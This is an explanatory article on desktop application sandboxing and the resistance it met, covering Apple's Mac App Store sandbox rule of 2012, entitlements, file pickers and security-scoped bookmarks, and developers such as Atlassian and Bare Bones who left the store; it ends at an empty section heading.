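# Why desktop application sandboxing met resistance from developers and users

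## What a desktop sandbox restricts and how a program is given access

A desktop sandbox enforces limits on which files, devices, network connections and other programs an application on a personal computer can reach. Apple brought a full version to the Mac in 2011, Microsoft followed with Windows 8 in 2012, and several Linux projects built their own in the years after. Many developers stayed outside these systems or asked for exemptions, and many users preferred the unconfined version of a program or approved whatever access it requested. The makers of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and operating other programs, now face much the same design choices.

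### Full user authority and least privilege

On a traditional desktop, a program has full user authority, meaning it may do anything that the person running it may do. A word processor is meant for editing letters and reports, but it can also open the user's SSH keys (small files that log the user in to remote servers) and the browser's cookies, which keep the user logged in to websites. Some browsers encrypt their cookies, which makes them harder to steal, but other programs can still open the folder that holds them. Programs can also change the files in that folder. *User Profiles* (2025), a study of the folders where browsers keep personal data, found that Firefox and Chromium record in ordinary files there which websites may use the camera, and that they accept any change to those files the next time they run. A word processor could therefore give a website access to the webcam.

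The practice of putting barriers between the users of a shared computer, but not between one user's programs, is older than the personal computer. Krstić (2013), in *A Practical Guide to the App Sandbox*, a talk to Apple's outside developers, traced it to the early days of Unix, when people ran code they had carried to the machine themselves on punch cards. Most computers now have a single user and run a great deal of code from strangers, so barriers between users protect little. *App Store Sandboxing*, a set of design notes from the Linux desktop project GNOME, describes the aim of a sandbox on a single-user machine as protecting the user and the user's data from programs.

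The principle of least privilege says that a program should have only the access its task requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave it its standard wording in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and argued that it chiefly limits the damage from an accident or error. Security courses still teach from that page, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in full in *Principles*. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, had credited the idea to David Edwards of the US National Security Agency. The principle has proved harder to apply to desktop programs than to Multics, an early time-sharing system, where Saltzer found no serious conflict between least privilege and what the system was meant to do, and blamed most violations on short-term programming convenience.

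### What the sandbox takes away

When a sandboxed program first runs, macOS creates a private folder for it, called a container. Krstić explained that the system then sets two variables so that the container appears to the program as the user's home folder. A program that looks up the home folder through Apple's functions gets the container, where it can read and write freely. It cannot open a file in the real home folder by its path. Most system files stay readable, according to Mothers Ruin, a developer of Mac inspection tools.

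A sandbox restricts more than access to files. Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox* lists other actions a sandboxed program may not take, including changing another program's preferences, quitting other programs, altering network settings and sending commands to arbitrary programs. A sandboxed program also may not simulate the user's clicks in an Open or Save dialog.

A program confined this tightly is safe but nearly useless. *Flatpaks, sandboxes and security* (2018), a post by a contributor to Flatpak, a Linux packaging system, compared desktop programs with network services. A service may need only one network port and one folder. A desktop program also needs things such as the screen, keyboard, fonts, sound, printing, notifications and removable disks, and its users expect them all to work. Much of the design of a desktop sandbox therefore deals with restoring access.

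### Declared permissions, file pickers and prompts

Desktop systems hand access back in three ways, and each puts the decision, and the cost, in a different place.

| | Declared permission | System file picker | Permission prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer, sometimes with a store reviewer | The user, by choosing a file | The user, by answering a question |
| When | Before the program runs | At the moment of use | While the program runs, usually at the first attempt |
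| Cost to the developer | Predicting every need and justifying it | Going through the system's dialog; extra code for any file the user did not pick | Handling a refusal at any point |
| Cost to the user | Standing access that is mostly out of sight | Almost nothing | An interruption, and a growing habit of agreeing |

A declared permission is an entry in a list inside the program's package; Apple calls these entries entitlements and Windows calls them capabilities. In the Mac App Store, a human reviewer compares the list with what the program does. Krstić gave the example of a timer that requests the user's address book, which would lead the reviewer to ask why. But the access is permanent, and Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012), in *User-Driven Access Control*, pointed out that a program can use it at any time, even when the user is doing nothing that calls for it. They also cited studies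 in which many Android programs requested more than they needed and users paid little attention to the lists that Android then showed at installation. The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes* (2026), an explainer from a site about Mac internals, notes that the Mac's Finder doesn't show users a program's entitlements or whether it has a sandbox. It adds that some lists are long enough to make one doubt the sandbox does much.

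The system file picker, also called a powerbox, treats the user's ordinary act of choosing a file as permission for the program to access it. When a sandboxed program needs an Open dialog, it calls a separate, trusted system process, which can see the user's files and draws the dialog for it. If the user picks a picture, the system extends the sandbox to include only that picture. Krstić stressed that the dialog looks exactly as it always did. Apple bars simulated clicks because a program that could press the dialog's buttons itself could grant itself access to any file on the disk. Windows and Linux use the same idea. Microsoft's *File access permissions* describes how programs built for the Universal Windows Platform, the Windows 10 application model, get access to extra locations through a picker or a declared capability. On Linux, services called portals show the user a similar dialog.

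Roesner and colleagues proposed that the system draw buttons inside a program's window that grant access to resources such as the camera, location and clipboard when the user clicks them. In their survey of popular Android programs, only 5% needed permanent access to such resources, which suggests that users' clicks could authorize most of what a phone program does. However, desktop software has problems with this approach when it works on folders full of interlinked documents, which phone programs rarely did in 2012.

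Permission prompts cover access that cannot be granted through the picker. They are easy to add to a system, but people stop reading them. Roesner and colleagues explained that a prompt seems pointless when the user already intends to grant access, and that people who see many such prompts learn to ignore them. *Aware* (2016), a proposal for controlling cameras and microphones on phones, cited an average of eight requests a minute for sensitive resources. Asking every time would mean 480 prompts an hour, so systems tend to ask once and remember the answer, which turns one click into a standing permission. Prompts also make more work for developers. A University of Washington (2016) lecture called Android 6.0's move to prompts at first use a big change, because programs now had to check for a permission or recover from its absence.

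People can click "Allow" without meaning to grant access. *Tricking Johnny into Granting Web Permissions* (Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and Nierstrasz, 2020) tested a browser game that got people clicking quickly and then exploited the webcam prompt. In three experiments with 40 participants each, the game tricked 95% of participants on mobile browsers, 72% on a desktop browser, and 47% on a desktop browser with a safeguard against hasty clicks. Because the game was an attack, these figures measure how easily a hostile page can trick people into clicking, not how often people misjudge a request they have read.

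### A photo editor, step by step

Suppose a user of a sandboxed photo editor on a Mac chooses File, then Open, and picks a picture called beach.raw. The file picker grants the editor access to that picture, and the editor opens it. So far the sandbox has caused no problems for the user or the developer.

Many photo editors keep their adjustments in a small settings file beside the picture, here beach.xmp. The sandbox blocks the editor from opening that file because the user did not pick it. Apple's remedy, called related items, lets the developer declare in advance that .xmp files belong with .raw files, so that access to one extends to the other if their names match. Krstić gave the similar example of a video player that needs the subtitles stored beside a film. Related items don't help if the editor keeps one settings file for a whole folder, under a name of its own. Quinn, in *Accessing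 linked files when sandboxed*, an answer from Apple's developer support, suggests finding the deepest folder that contains all the files and having the user pick that. Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox* confirms that this gives the program access to everything in the folder and its subfolders. If some of the files are in Pictures and others in Documents, that folder is the user's home folder, and picking it restores most of the access the sandbox took away.

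The developer could instead declare a permission for the Pictures folder. This spares the user the extra dialog but gives the editor access to every picture in that folder all the time.

Next the user wants a plug-in, an add-on from another company that removes noise from pictures. Picking a file lets the editor read it, but Apple's rules do not let a sandboxed program run other programs from places the user has picked. Those programs must be in the editor's own package, in its container, or in a folder it shares with related programs. Code that runs inside the editor is also subject to the editor's sandbox. If the plug-in needs a database of camera lenses stored elsewhere, the editor must have access to that database, so its developer would have to declare permissions for add-ons that other companies have not yet written. If the database is in another program's container, macOS 14 and later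 show a permission prompt to the user, who may not know what a container is. Scripts raise a similar problem, and Apple's solution was to let a script run without sandbox restrictions if the user drags it into a special folder.

When the user quits the editor and reopens it the next morning, a picture chosen from the system's list of recent files still opens, because macOS treats recent items as a special case, according to Krstić. The editor also tries to reopen yesterday's pictures from its own list of file locations, but it can't, because access granted through the picker ends when the program quits. Krstić defended this as the only reasonable default, since a program's access would otherwise grow without limit. But in *Sandboxing and file references* (McBride, 2011), an exchange on an Apple mailing list, one developer complained that a sandboxed program could not keep lasting references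 to files at all, and McBride asked how Xcode, Apple's own programming tool, could ever work that way when its projects point to so many files.

Apple's answer was the security-scoped bookmark. While the editor still has access to a picture, it requests a block of data from the system that stands for that access, and stores it. After a restart the editor does the following:

1. It hands the stored bookmark back to the system, which returns the picture's location.
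2. If the system reports that the bookmark is out of date, the editor makes a new one and saves it.
3. It calls a function to start access, reads or writes the picture, and calls another to stop.

If a developer forgets the last call, unreleased grants pile up until the picker stops working for that program, and only a restart clears them. *Modern AppKit File Permissions*, a post on a Mac developer's weblog, observes that the contents of a single folder may actually be stored in several places, each of which needs its own bookmark and perhaps another request to the user. A later post there, *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based Access*, complains that bookmarks keep breaking. Linux portals instead let a program keep its access to a picked file after a restart by default. This saves developers the work of managing bookmarks, but a user in the forum thread *Flatpak pdf reader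 has access to all previously opened files* was alarmed to discover it.

The file picker works when a task needs only the file the user picked. A photo editor works with a set of files and add-ons connected in ways the user never sees, and a dialog about one file cannot convey that. Saltzer's "programming convenience" does not describe this difficulty well, because some of it comes from the task itself.

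### An honest program with a bug, and a hostile one

The benefit of sandboxing depends on the threat. An attacker may take over a legitimate program through a bug, for example with a malformed picture that makes a photo editor run the attacker's code, or the program's author may have written it to do harm.

Apple built its sandbox mainly to protect users of honest programs. Apple's *App Sandbox* says the purpose is to contain damage if a program "becomes compromised". Careful programmers still need this protection, because even a small program relies on millions of lines of other people's code. Krstić gave the example of TextEdit, the Mac's simple word processor. An attacker who takes over the sandboxed version gets only the files open at the time, and needs further bugs, probably in the core of the operating system, to get anything else. A developer's own list of permissions works well for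 this purpose, since an honest developer tries to keep it short. Salaün's *Landlock*, a paper on a Linux mechanism with which programs confine themselves, reasons similarly that any trusted program can turn malicious once compromised, and that its developer is best placed to say in advance what it should be able to reach. Roesner and colleagues argued against showing permission lists to users, but still wanted them to limit what a compromised program could do.

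A sandbox protects less as the program is given more permissions. If a photo editor can read all pictures, use the camera and connect to the internet, an attacker who takes it over can do all of that too. Apple's remedy is to split the program into parts with separate sandboxes, so that the part that connects to the internet cannot read the pictures, but this adds to the developer's work.

The developer's list of requested permissions gives little protection by itself against a hostile program, because the attacker wrote it. A store reviewer or the user, when prompted, has to refuse the requests. The file picker protects better, since a hostile program still gets only what the user picks, though it can give a false reason for requesting a whole folder and can send whatever it receives over the network. On the Mac, an attacker can more simply leave out the sandbox and distribute the program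 outside the App Store, where sandboxing is optional. An optional sandbox therefore burdens honest developers, and it protects their users against bugs in those developers' programs.

### Why phones could start confined

The sandbox was always mandatory on the iPhone. Krstić told developers in 2013 that all 50 billion programs downloaded from Apple's phone store had run in one. It was also stricter than the Mac's, because an iPhone container holds the program and all of its documents, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *The app sandbox and how it protects* (2016). A photo editor that keeps its pictures in its own container has much less need for a picker, a bookmark or a rule about neighbouring files.

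Apple could impose this because no outside developer had iPhone programs that relied on free access to the disk, no user had folders of old documents on the phone, and Apple's store was the only official way to install anything. Roesner and colleagues observed that isolation makes it awkward to work on the same data in several programs, but people who had never done that on a phone did not have to change their habits.

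The Mac and Windows already had decades of software that opened files by their paths, loaded add-ons from anywhere and controlled other programs. A developer who found the sandbox too burdensome could sell the same program without it from a website.

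## The Mac App Store sandbox rule of 2012 and the developers who left

When Apple opened the Mac App Store in January 2011, the programs sold there ran with the user's full permissions. Over the next year and a half, Apple made the sandbox a condition of selling in the store, and a number of developers withdrew their programs. Many of them also had other complaints about the store, so identifying which departures the sandbox caused takes some care.

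### Two postponed deadlines

Apple presented the sandbox to outside developers at its annual conference in June 2011, as part of Mac OS X 10.7 (Lion), which went on sale that July. Krstić (2011), in *App Sandbox and the Mac App Store*, told them that every program they submitted to the store from November would have to use it. Apple later emailed developers postponing the rule to 1 March 2012, according to MacRumors' *Mac App Store Sandboxing Requirement Pushed to March as Uncertainty Looms*. The programs at risk included remote controls for iTunes, file browsers, backup tools and utilities that respond to system-wide keyboard shortcuts.

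On 21 February 2012, nine days before the new deadline, Apple moved it again, to 1 June. Apple said this would allow time to adopt new entitlements in version 10.7.3 of the system and new functions in its programming tools, according to the announcement reproduced in MacRumors' *Apple Extends Deadline for Sandboxing of Mac App Store Apps*. Apple's *FAQs on App Sandboxing* (2012) added that programs already in the store could stay, and that Apple would still accept bug-fix updates to them without a sandbox. But from 1 June, a developer who wanted to add features to one of these programs had to sandbox it.

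Developers needed the extra time because security-scoped bookmarks, which let a program reopen files after a restart, arrived only with Lion 10.7.3. Michael Tsai, a Mac developer, noted in *Sandbox Deadline* (2012) that the first three releases of Lion lacked them and that Apple had documented them only a few days before the second postponement. Anyone trying to meet the November deadline would have had to do without them.

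### What the rule required

A developer turns the sandbox on with one entitlement and uses others to request further access. Apple's tools sign the list of entitlements into the program. Krstić explained that a program with only the sandbox entitlement can reach its own container and little else. Without further entitlements, it cannot use the network, printer, camera or microphone, or even show an Open or Save dialog.

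*Sandboxing on macOS* (2024), a technical overview, describes how the system enforces the sandbox. macOS applies it very early in a program's launch, and the program cannot remove it afterwards. Whenever the program tries an operation such as opening a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the attempt against rules that refuse most things by default, and returns an error if it is refused. A running program can gain access to another file if a process that already has access issues a token for it, which the program then presents to the kernel.

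Errors of this kind broke working code in places developers did not expect. Krstić gave the example of a program that saves a document carefully, by writing the new version to a second file and then swapping it for the old one. In the sandbox the first step fails, because the user chose only one file name in the Save dialog. Apple had functions that supplied a permitted location for the second file, but developers who had written this step by hand had to find and replace it. Programs that wrote temporary files to the usual shared folder also failed.

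The store's requirements covered every executable in the package, including small helper tools. Developers had to explain at submission why they needed each entitlement. If a program launched a tool directly, the tool inherited the program's sandbox and could not opt out.

Lion also stopped sandboxed programs from sending Apple events, the messages Mac programs use to give each other commands. Sandboxed programs could still receive them, so users could still control those programs with scripts. Krstić (2012) explained in *The OS X App Sandbox* that a program able to send Apple events could get around any limit on files by commanding the Finder, any limit on the network by commanding Safari, and every limit by commanding Terminal, the Mac's window for typed commands.

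Apple knew that some programs could not work within these limits, and it offered temporary exceptions for them. *App Sandbox Temporary Exception Entitlements* lists exceptions for sending Apple events to named programs, for reading or changing files at fixed locations, and for contacting certain system services. Apple asks developers to explain each exception they request, according to *App Sandbox information*. In 2011 Krstić called the exceptions transitional, which led developers to fear that their programs might stop working. In 2013 he told them that an approved exception would keep working in copies already sold, but that Apple might refuse new versions that still relied on it once a better mechanism existed. Krstić also complained that developers were asking for control of the Finder and Terminal, or for access to the whole disk, which amounted to switching the sandbox off.

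It's hard to tell how many such requests Apple approved. In January 2013, Graham Cox, a Mac developer who had not got exceptions for broad file access past the reviewers, asked on an Apple mailing list whether anyone else ever had (quoted in McBride, 2013).

### Apple's reasons

Apple's main argument was that desktop security had focused almost entirely on preventing attacks and very little on limiting the damage when one succeeded. Krstić (2011), in *Introducing App Sandbox*, compared this to a car with good brakes but no seatbelts. In his example, an attacker who took over a sandboxed version of Adium, a popular chat program, would get only the files that the user had sent or received since last opening it. He made the same point in 2013 using TextEdit.

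This argument about the damage a break-in can do is sound, but Krstić had less evidence about how often Mac users suffered one. He cited the worldwide growth in malicious software, from about 100,000 known samples in 2004 to more than a million in 2008, and the rise of programs that steal data, but he also said that Mac users had mostly been spared. Apple was therefore asking developers to take on certain and immediate work to protect against attacks that few of their customers had experienced.

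Apple also deliberately kept the list of entitlements short. Lion had fewer than 15 and its successor, Mountain Lion, had about 20, while Krstić put Android's permissions in the hundreds. He wanted each entitlement to be simple enough for an ordinary user to understand, although Apple did not show them to users. He thought asking users to make security decisions was hopeless, and compared it to a car asking the driver, just before a crash, whether to deploy the airbag. But with a short list and no prompts, a developer whose program did something unusual could use only the temporary exceptions.

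### Sourcetree, feature by feature

In February 2012 Atlassian announced that it would send no more updates of its program Sourcetree to the Mac App Store after 1 March. Its explanation was the most detailed account of how the sandbox rule affected a working program (Atlassian, 2012). Sourcetree is a graphical program for Git, a tool that programmers use to record every change to a project. Git keeps a project and its history in a folder called a repository, and a programmer may have dozens of them.

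| What Sourcetree did | Rule that broke it | Apple's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a typed or pasted folder path | A program gets only what the user picks or drags in | None for typed paths |
| Show the state of every saved repository | Access through the picker ends when the program quits | Bookmarks, from 10.7.3 |
| Use existing SSH keys and Git settings | The container replaces the home folder | No general remedy |
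| Open Terminal at a project's folder | No Apple events to other programs | A temporary exception, which Apple came to discourage for Terminal |
| Open a settings file in a particular editor | Files open only in their default program | None when Atlassian wrote |
| Cancel a download in progress | A program may not stop other processes | Fixed in 10.7.3 |

Sourcetree used typed paths to save its users work. When someone pasted in the web address of a project, Sourcetree suggested a place for the copy by adding the last part of the address to the path of the user's usual projects folder. Most people could accept the suggestion by clicking OK. In the sandbox, they would have had to browse to a folder every time, because the system cannot distinguish a path the user typed from one supplied by an attacker's code running inside the program. Bookmarks later removed some of this work. Picking a folder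 also grants access to everything inside it, so a user could pick the projects folder once and Sourcetree could keep suggesting places within it, but any path outside it would still need the picker.

The loss of access at restart was more serious. Sourcetree's main window listed all the user's repositories and showed which had unsaved work. Atlassian estimated that the sandbox would deny Sourcetree access to 90% of them after a restart. Apple had acknowledged the problem in replies to bug reports, and developers had more or less agreed to request a temporary exception for every file on the disk. Apple documented the bookmark interface just after Atlassian published its announcement. Atlassian added a note about this, remarking that Apple had left it late with less than two weeks to go, but did not change its decision.

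Bookmarks addressed this complaint. A program can keep one for a folder as well as a file, and the system ties each to the user and program that created it, so other programs can't use a stolen bookmark. But bookmarks were not easy to adopt. Cox (2012) had an image browser that remembered a list of folders, which he said had been easy before sandboxing. Six months after Apple documented bookmarks, he called restoring that list "a seriously difficult proposition" and asked whether the sandbox was the most hateful programming interface Apple had ever made.

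Programmers who use Git usually already have SSH keys and settings files in their home folder, and Sourcetree picked these up automatically. In the sandbox, it would look in its container instead and find nothing. Apple offered a way to bring existing files into the container the first time a sandboxed program ran, so Atlassian tried it on the SSH settings. Sourcetree then worked, but Apple's tool could only move files, not copy them, so every other program that needed those keys would have stopped working. The alternative was to have users import their keys by hand, and do so again whenever they changed something. Atlassian pointed out that rival programs sold outside the store would still find the settings automatically.

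An exception for files in the home folder can give a program access to the folder that holds the keys. But Quinn, of Apple's developer support, wrote in *Access dot folder file from macOS app with App Sandbox* that in his experience the store's reviewers typically reject such exceptions because they think bookmarks and later additions have replaced them. He also warned that the folder is very sensitive, and suggested putting the code that reads it in a separate component that can return only one particular key. A Git client needs the files that an attacker would most like to steal, so any remedy would have given up some of the sandbox's protection.

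Atlassian's Sourcetree had a button that used Apple events to open a Terminal window in the project's folder. Atlassian could have requested a temporary exception, but a program that may send any command to Terminal can escape its sandbox. Mountain Lion introduced a narrower alternative in which the program that receives commands sorts them into groups, and a sandboxed program requests only the groups it needs. Apple's Mail, for example, offered a group for composing a message that excluded the command to send it. This works only if the receiving program can offer a group that is both harmless and useful, which is difficult for Terminal because its purpose is to run any command. Atlassian had suggested that the system ask for the user's permission before one program first controlled another, but Apple closed Atlassian's report as a known issue.

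Atlassian could have kept Sourcetree in the store by using exceptions and accepting the remaining losses. It decided not to because it would have had to justify the exceptions at every update to reviewers it had found inconsistent. It had already appealed several rejections and won every appeal. Atlassian called sandboxing fundamentally a good idea, but thought Apple had designed this version for programs that open a document, edit it and save it.

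Sourcetree is the clearest case of an app leaving the store because of the sandbox. Atlassian gave the updates away on its own site, so it had no paid upgrades and no commission to avoid. Its complaints about reviewers were mostly about the sandbox exceptions it would need.

### Other programs that left or stayed out

Smile's TextExpander replaces short abbreviations with longer text as the user types in any program. Smile's *Why isn't TextExpander 5 available in the Mac App Store?* states that the program cannot be sandboxed under Apple's restrictions and that the store version cannot receive new features. It cannot be sandboxed because it has to observe keystrokes everywhere on the Mac, according to a Macworld report quoted in *TextExpander 4 Leaves Mac App Store* (2012). The exception for Apple events would not have helped much. Leancrew's *The App Store, sandboxing, and AppleScript* (2011)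 had already pointed out that each exception names the program it applies to, whereas TextExpander and the script launcher FastScripts have to work with every program the user might own. Unlike Sourcetree, TextExpander could not have stayed in the store by giving up some conveniences, because the sandbox forbade its basic function.

The Verge's *Sandbox of frustration* reports that the developers of Alfred, which launches programs and automates tasks from the keyboard, kept the paid version out of the store because it would have lost several features that rely on scripts. The free version stayed, with updates limited to critical bug fixes. In *TeXpad (LaTeX iPad editor app) dev's blog post on Mac OS X*, Koch (2012) told a mailing list that sandboxing was why TeXShop, an editor for scientific documents, had never been submitted. Counts of departures omit programs like TeXShop that were never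 in the store.

Manton Reece had several reasons for withdrawing Clipstart, a program for organizing videos, from the Mac App Store. In *Sandboxing and Clipstart* (2012), he explained that the program depended on finding video files anywhere on the user's disks. He might have obtained exceptions and cut some features, but he preferred to spend all his time on new ones. He also thought Clipstart suited the store badly because people would want to try it before trusting it with their videos, and the store had no trials. He called sandboxing "the latest and most significant in a series of frustrations". A few days later Apple postponed the deadline, and Reece wrote in *Sandboxing follow-up* (2012) that he would still leave, but at his own pace. His description of sandboxing and his decision to leave despite the postponement suggest that it was his main reason.

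Three smaller cases also involved the sandbox to some degree. Digital Rebellion's *Post Haste no longer available from the Mac App Store* says the sandbox made the file-management program awkward to use, and that planned features such as scripting would have broken the store's rules anyway. Kevin Walzer left in September 2012 after reviewers had rejected his programs three times, at least partly because of the permissions he requested. *Code by Kevin Leaves the Mac App Store* (2012) quotes him as saying that he could not even use a system command to open his product's web page in Safari. iClarified's *Mac App Store Sandbox Leaves Developers Frustrated* (2012) printed an email in which Tao Effect, the maker of the encryption program Espionage, told customers that the June deadline had forced it to remove version 3. Espionage 3 had been in the store before the deadline, so Apple's published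 terms should have allowed it to stay and receive bug fixes. The email did not explain the discrepancy.

Many developers had no such trouble. Paul Haddad, who worked on the Twitter program Tweetbot, told The Verge that sandboxing it had meant clicking some checkboxes, and the developer of a simple program called DoOneThing had the same experience. The change was harder for Day One, a diary program. Its developers spent weeks on it, had to keep all diary files in one place, and moved a popular command-line tool out of the store into a separate download. Krstić claimed in 2013 that most developers had adopted the sandbox without difficulty, but he gave no figures. The developers' accounts suggest that the work depended mainly on how much access a program needed beyond its own documents.

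### Postbox and the other complaints about the store

The departure of Postbox, an email program, drew the most comment in July 2012. In *The Mac App Store's future of irrelevance*, Marco Arment, the developer of the reading program Instapaper, interpreted Postbox's announcement to mean that the company had put up with the store's lack of paid upgrades until sandboxing became the last straw.

Sherman Dickman, the founder of Postbox, gave a different explanation. He complained that the store had no free trials, discounted upgrades, volume discounts or site licences, and gave him no information about his customers. The Verge, which quoted him, described these reasons as unrelated to sandboxing. Postbox's own shop already offered all of this. *Postbox and the Mac App Store* (2012) quotes Dickman as writing that Apple's store was not changing quickly enough to support version 3 on the same terms.

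Dickman did have one complaint similar to the others, which was that Postbox had needed a separate version for the store, without add-ons or links to Apple's calendar and photo programs. He attributed this to the store's general guidelines. Krstić had told developers in 2011 that the sandbox would largely enforce restrictions already in the guidelines, so a program could lose features to the store's rules before sandboxing was required. Atlassian's experience shows that the sandbox also went further than the guidelines, because reviewers had previously approved everything Sourcetree did. Arment's guess is not enough evidence to count Postbox as a departure caused by the sandbox.

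The lack of paid upgrades was a serious grievance separate from the sandbox. Developers traditionally sold a major new version to existing customers at a discount, but the store had no way to do this. Mueller (2012), in *Brent Simmons on Deflation and Introductory Pricing*, explained that he usually charged previous owners of VoodooPad, his note-taking program, about half price. In the store he would have to withdraw version 4, list version 5 as a new product, and either charge everyone the full price or give everyone an introductory one. Omni Group's *We're unable to offer upgrade pricing for Mac App Store purchases* describes how the company had sold through both the store and its own site since the store opened, with trials and upgrade discounts only on its site. MacRumors' *Apple Prevents Omni Group From Offering Discounted Mac App Store Upgrades* (2013) reported that Apple stopped the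 company when it tried to extend those discounts to people who had bought from the store.

Apple's 30% commission on each sale gave every developer of a paid program a financial reason to sell directly, but it predated the sandbox rule, so it cannot by itself explain why developers left in 2012. Neither Atlassian nor Reece mentioned the commission. Developers also complained about slow reviews, which mattered more once a program needed exceptions that a reviewer had to judge each time.

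The design program Sketch left the Mac App Store in 2015. Its makers cited reviews that took at least a week, technical limits including the sandbox, and the lack of upgrade pricing, but wrote that many of these would not have concerned them much in isolation. It is impossible to say how much the sandbox contributed to the decision.

Apple gave developers a reason to stay in the store by allowing only programs sold there to use iCloud, its service for syncing files across devices. According to the columnist Andy Ihnatko, as quoted by iClarified, developers had to move to iCloud because Apple had shut down its older syncing service, and using iCloud required being in the store and therefore adopting the sandbox. The Verge reported that most developers felt they had to comply. The iCloud rule probably kept some developers from leaving over the sandbox, so the number who left may understate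 how many disliked it.

### Who paid for a departure

Apple's FAQ confirmed that programs sold outside the store did not need a sandbox. The remaining fear was that Apple might one day stop Macs from running such programs. Apple largely removed that fear in February 2012 by announcing Gatekeeper, a Mountain Lion feature that checks who made a downloaded program. Apple's *10.8 Changes* explains that Gatekeeper by default allows programs from the store and those signed by developers Apple has identified. According to Engadget's *App-ocalypse soon* (2012), registering as a developer cost $99 a year.

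Reece wrote that Gatekeeper gave him "a way out", since he did not think Apple would have built it if the company planned to abandon programs sold outside the store. He expected features that could not work in a sandbox to become a selling point. Alfred's developers welcomed Gatekeeper for the same reason, and Atlassian promised to sign Sourcetree so that it would run under the default settings. Krstić presented Gatekeeper and the sandbox as complementary, because Gatekeeper guards against the hostile programs that the sandbox was not built to stop. In practice, Apple required developers outside the store only to sign their programs for Gatekeeper, and many were happy to do so.

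Developers who left lost access to the store's customers, its payment system, iCloud and notifications sent over the internet, although Haddad pointed out that a running program could still show its own notifications. They also kept the commission, could charge for upgrades and could release updates when they chose. Leaving was often worthwhile for a company that already had a website and a shop, as Postbox and Omni did.

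Customers who had bought from the store had less choice. Smile left TextExpander 3 there for people to reinstall, but anyone who wanted new features had to download a newer version from Smile's site and buy an upgrade. The upgrade to version 4 cost $15, against $35 for a new licence, according to the Macworld report as copied by MacSurfer, and was free to anyone who had bought the program after 15 January 2012. Developers often charge for major versions, so the sandbox caused only part of that inconvenience. Reece charged his store customers nothing, but he had to write code to recognize the receipt file the store leaves on a buyer's Mac. He also promised serial numbers to people who wanted to install Clipstart on a computer that had never had the store version.

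Such arrangements could fail in small ways. In a comment on *Mac App Store Failure*, Greg Slepak's post about Tao Effect leaving the store, a customer wrote that he had bought Espionage but no longer had it installed, so he had no receipt file to prove it. Slepak replied that the customer must have looked in the wrong place or bought it elsewhere, and directed him to email support. Buyers had not needed to keep serial numbers or installers for programs from the store, and those who relied on this convenience were the least prepared when a program left.

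### Arment's and Jalkut's criticisms

Arment thought this loss of trust would do more harm than the absence of any one program. In the store's first year he had bought everything he could there, paid again for programs he already owned, and chosen the store's version even when it cost more. After the rule took effect, he no longer believed a program he bought would still be in the store a year later, so he expected to buy from developers directly. If other customers did the same, fewer developers could rely on store sales alone or build on iCloud, and Apple would lose any chance of making the store the only source of Mac software. He predicted the store might become a flea market that people rarely visited for serious purchases.

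He was wrong, or at least unsupported, about Postbox, and his evidence about customers was mainly his own behaviour. But the argument does not depend on Postbox. People had bought TextExpander and Clipstart from the store, and both stopped receiving new features there because of a rule introduced later. Apple could have required sandboxing from the store's first day, as it had on the iPhone, and then nobody would have bought a program there that later stopped getting new features because of the rule.

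In Red Sweater's *Fix The Sandbox* (2012), Daniel Jalkut, the developer of FastScripts and the blogging program MarsEdit, argued that Apple should aim to sandbox nearly every Mac program, including those sold outside the store, but could do so only if the list of entitlements covered everything users reasonably expect. Apple's reviewers had approved the programs already in the store and Apple's customers had bought them, so he proposed that if one of those programs could not work in the sandbox, Apple should treat that as a bug in the sandbox and add an entitlement. He also wanted users to be able to see and change each program's entitlements.

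A reader, Travis Butler, objected to showing the list to users. He gave the example of Path, a social network whose phone app had uploaded people's address books. A user might well approve its access to contacts and the internet without realizing that the two together would let it do this. The objection is good, and close to Krstić's own view of prompts, but it does not answer Jalkut's main point, since a longer list would help developers even if users never saw it.

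The longer list of entitlements would have helped some programs much more than others. Sourcetree lost access to repositories because of a gap in the sandbox's design, which Apple filled with bookmarks while leaving the user in control of which folders the program could reach. An entitlement that brought TextExpander back to the store would have had to let it watch every keystroke and type into any program. Its sandbox would then have confined very little, because an attacker who took over TextExpander could have collected passwords and typed commands into Terminal.

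Apple added entitlements slowly and did not extend the sandbox requirement to all Mac software. *Sandboxing on macOS* found in 2024 that the store still required the App Sandbox, and that many large programs sold elsewhere used custom sandbox rules instead because Apple's version was too inflexible for them. Their developers write those rules with older functions that Apple officially discourages outside developers from using but still uses for its own programs.

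## BBEdit's departure and return, and how many Mac programs are sandboxed

BBEdit, a text editor for programmers and web authors, left the Mac App Store in 2014 and returned in 2019 as a sandboxed app. Its maker, Bare Bones Software, has published detailed notes on what the sandbox interfered with and how the company worked around those problems. Two studies have counted how many Mac programs run in a sandbox, both inside and outside the store. Counts of this kind treat BBEdit as confined even when its user has given it access to almost every file on the Mac, so the studies' favorable figures may overstate the success of Apple's 2012 rule.

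### Why Bare Bones left in 2014

BBEdit was one of the first programs on sale when the store opened. Bare Bones Software's *Mac App Store FAQs for BBEdit Customers* attributes its withdrawal to "technical and business constraints". Rich Siegel, the company's founder, explained the decision more fully at a conference in Montreal in October 2014. According to *BBEdit at Max Q* (Snell, 2014), Siegel listed his complaints and said of each that it was not the reason. Apple's 30% commission was a lot of money, but it paid for real services. Apple did not tell him who his customers were. Marketing in the store was difficult. The submission rules, which included the sandbox, were hard to follow and had pushed some of BBEdit's features into separate downloads. Apple's programming tools also caused trouble, and one BBEdit update silently crashed the tool for submitting programs.

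Siegel argued that these frustrations added up, and that many arrived at the very end of a release, when the company was already under the most pressure. He decided the store was not worth the stress but did not rule out coming back.

BBEdit is therefore a weaker example of a departure caused by the sandbox than Sourcetree is. Daniel Jalkut, who in 2012 had urged Apple to fix the sandbox, wrote in Bitsplitting's *Mac Sandboxing* (2018) that its limits were chief among the reasons BBEdit and another program, Transmit, had left. Siegel himself gave the sandbox a much smaller part. He may have been tactful to keep the option of returning, but nothing in Snell's report suggests that the sandbox alone would have made him leave.

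### What Apple had changed by 2018

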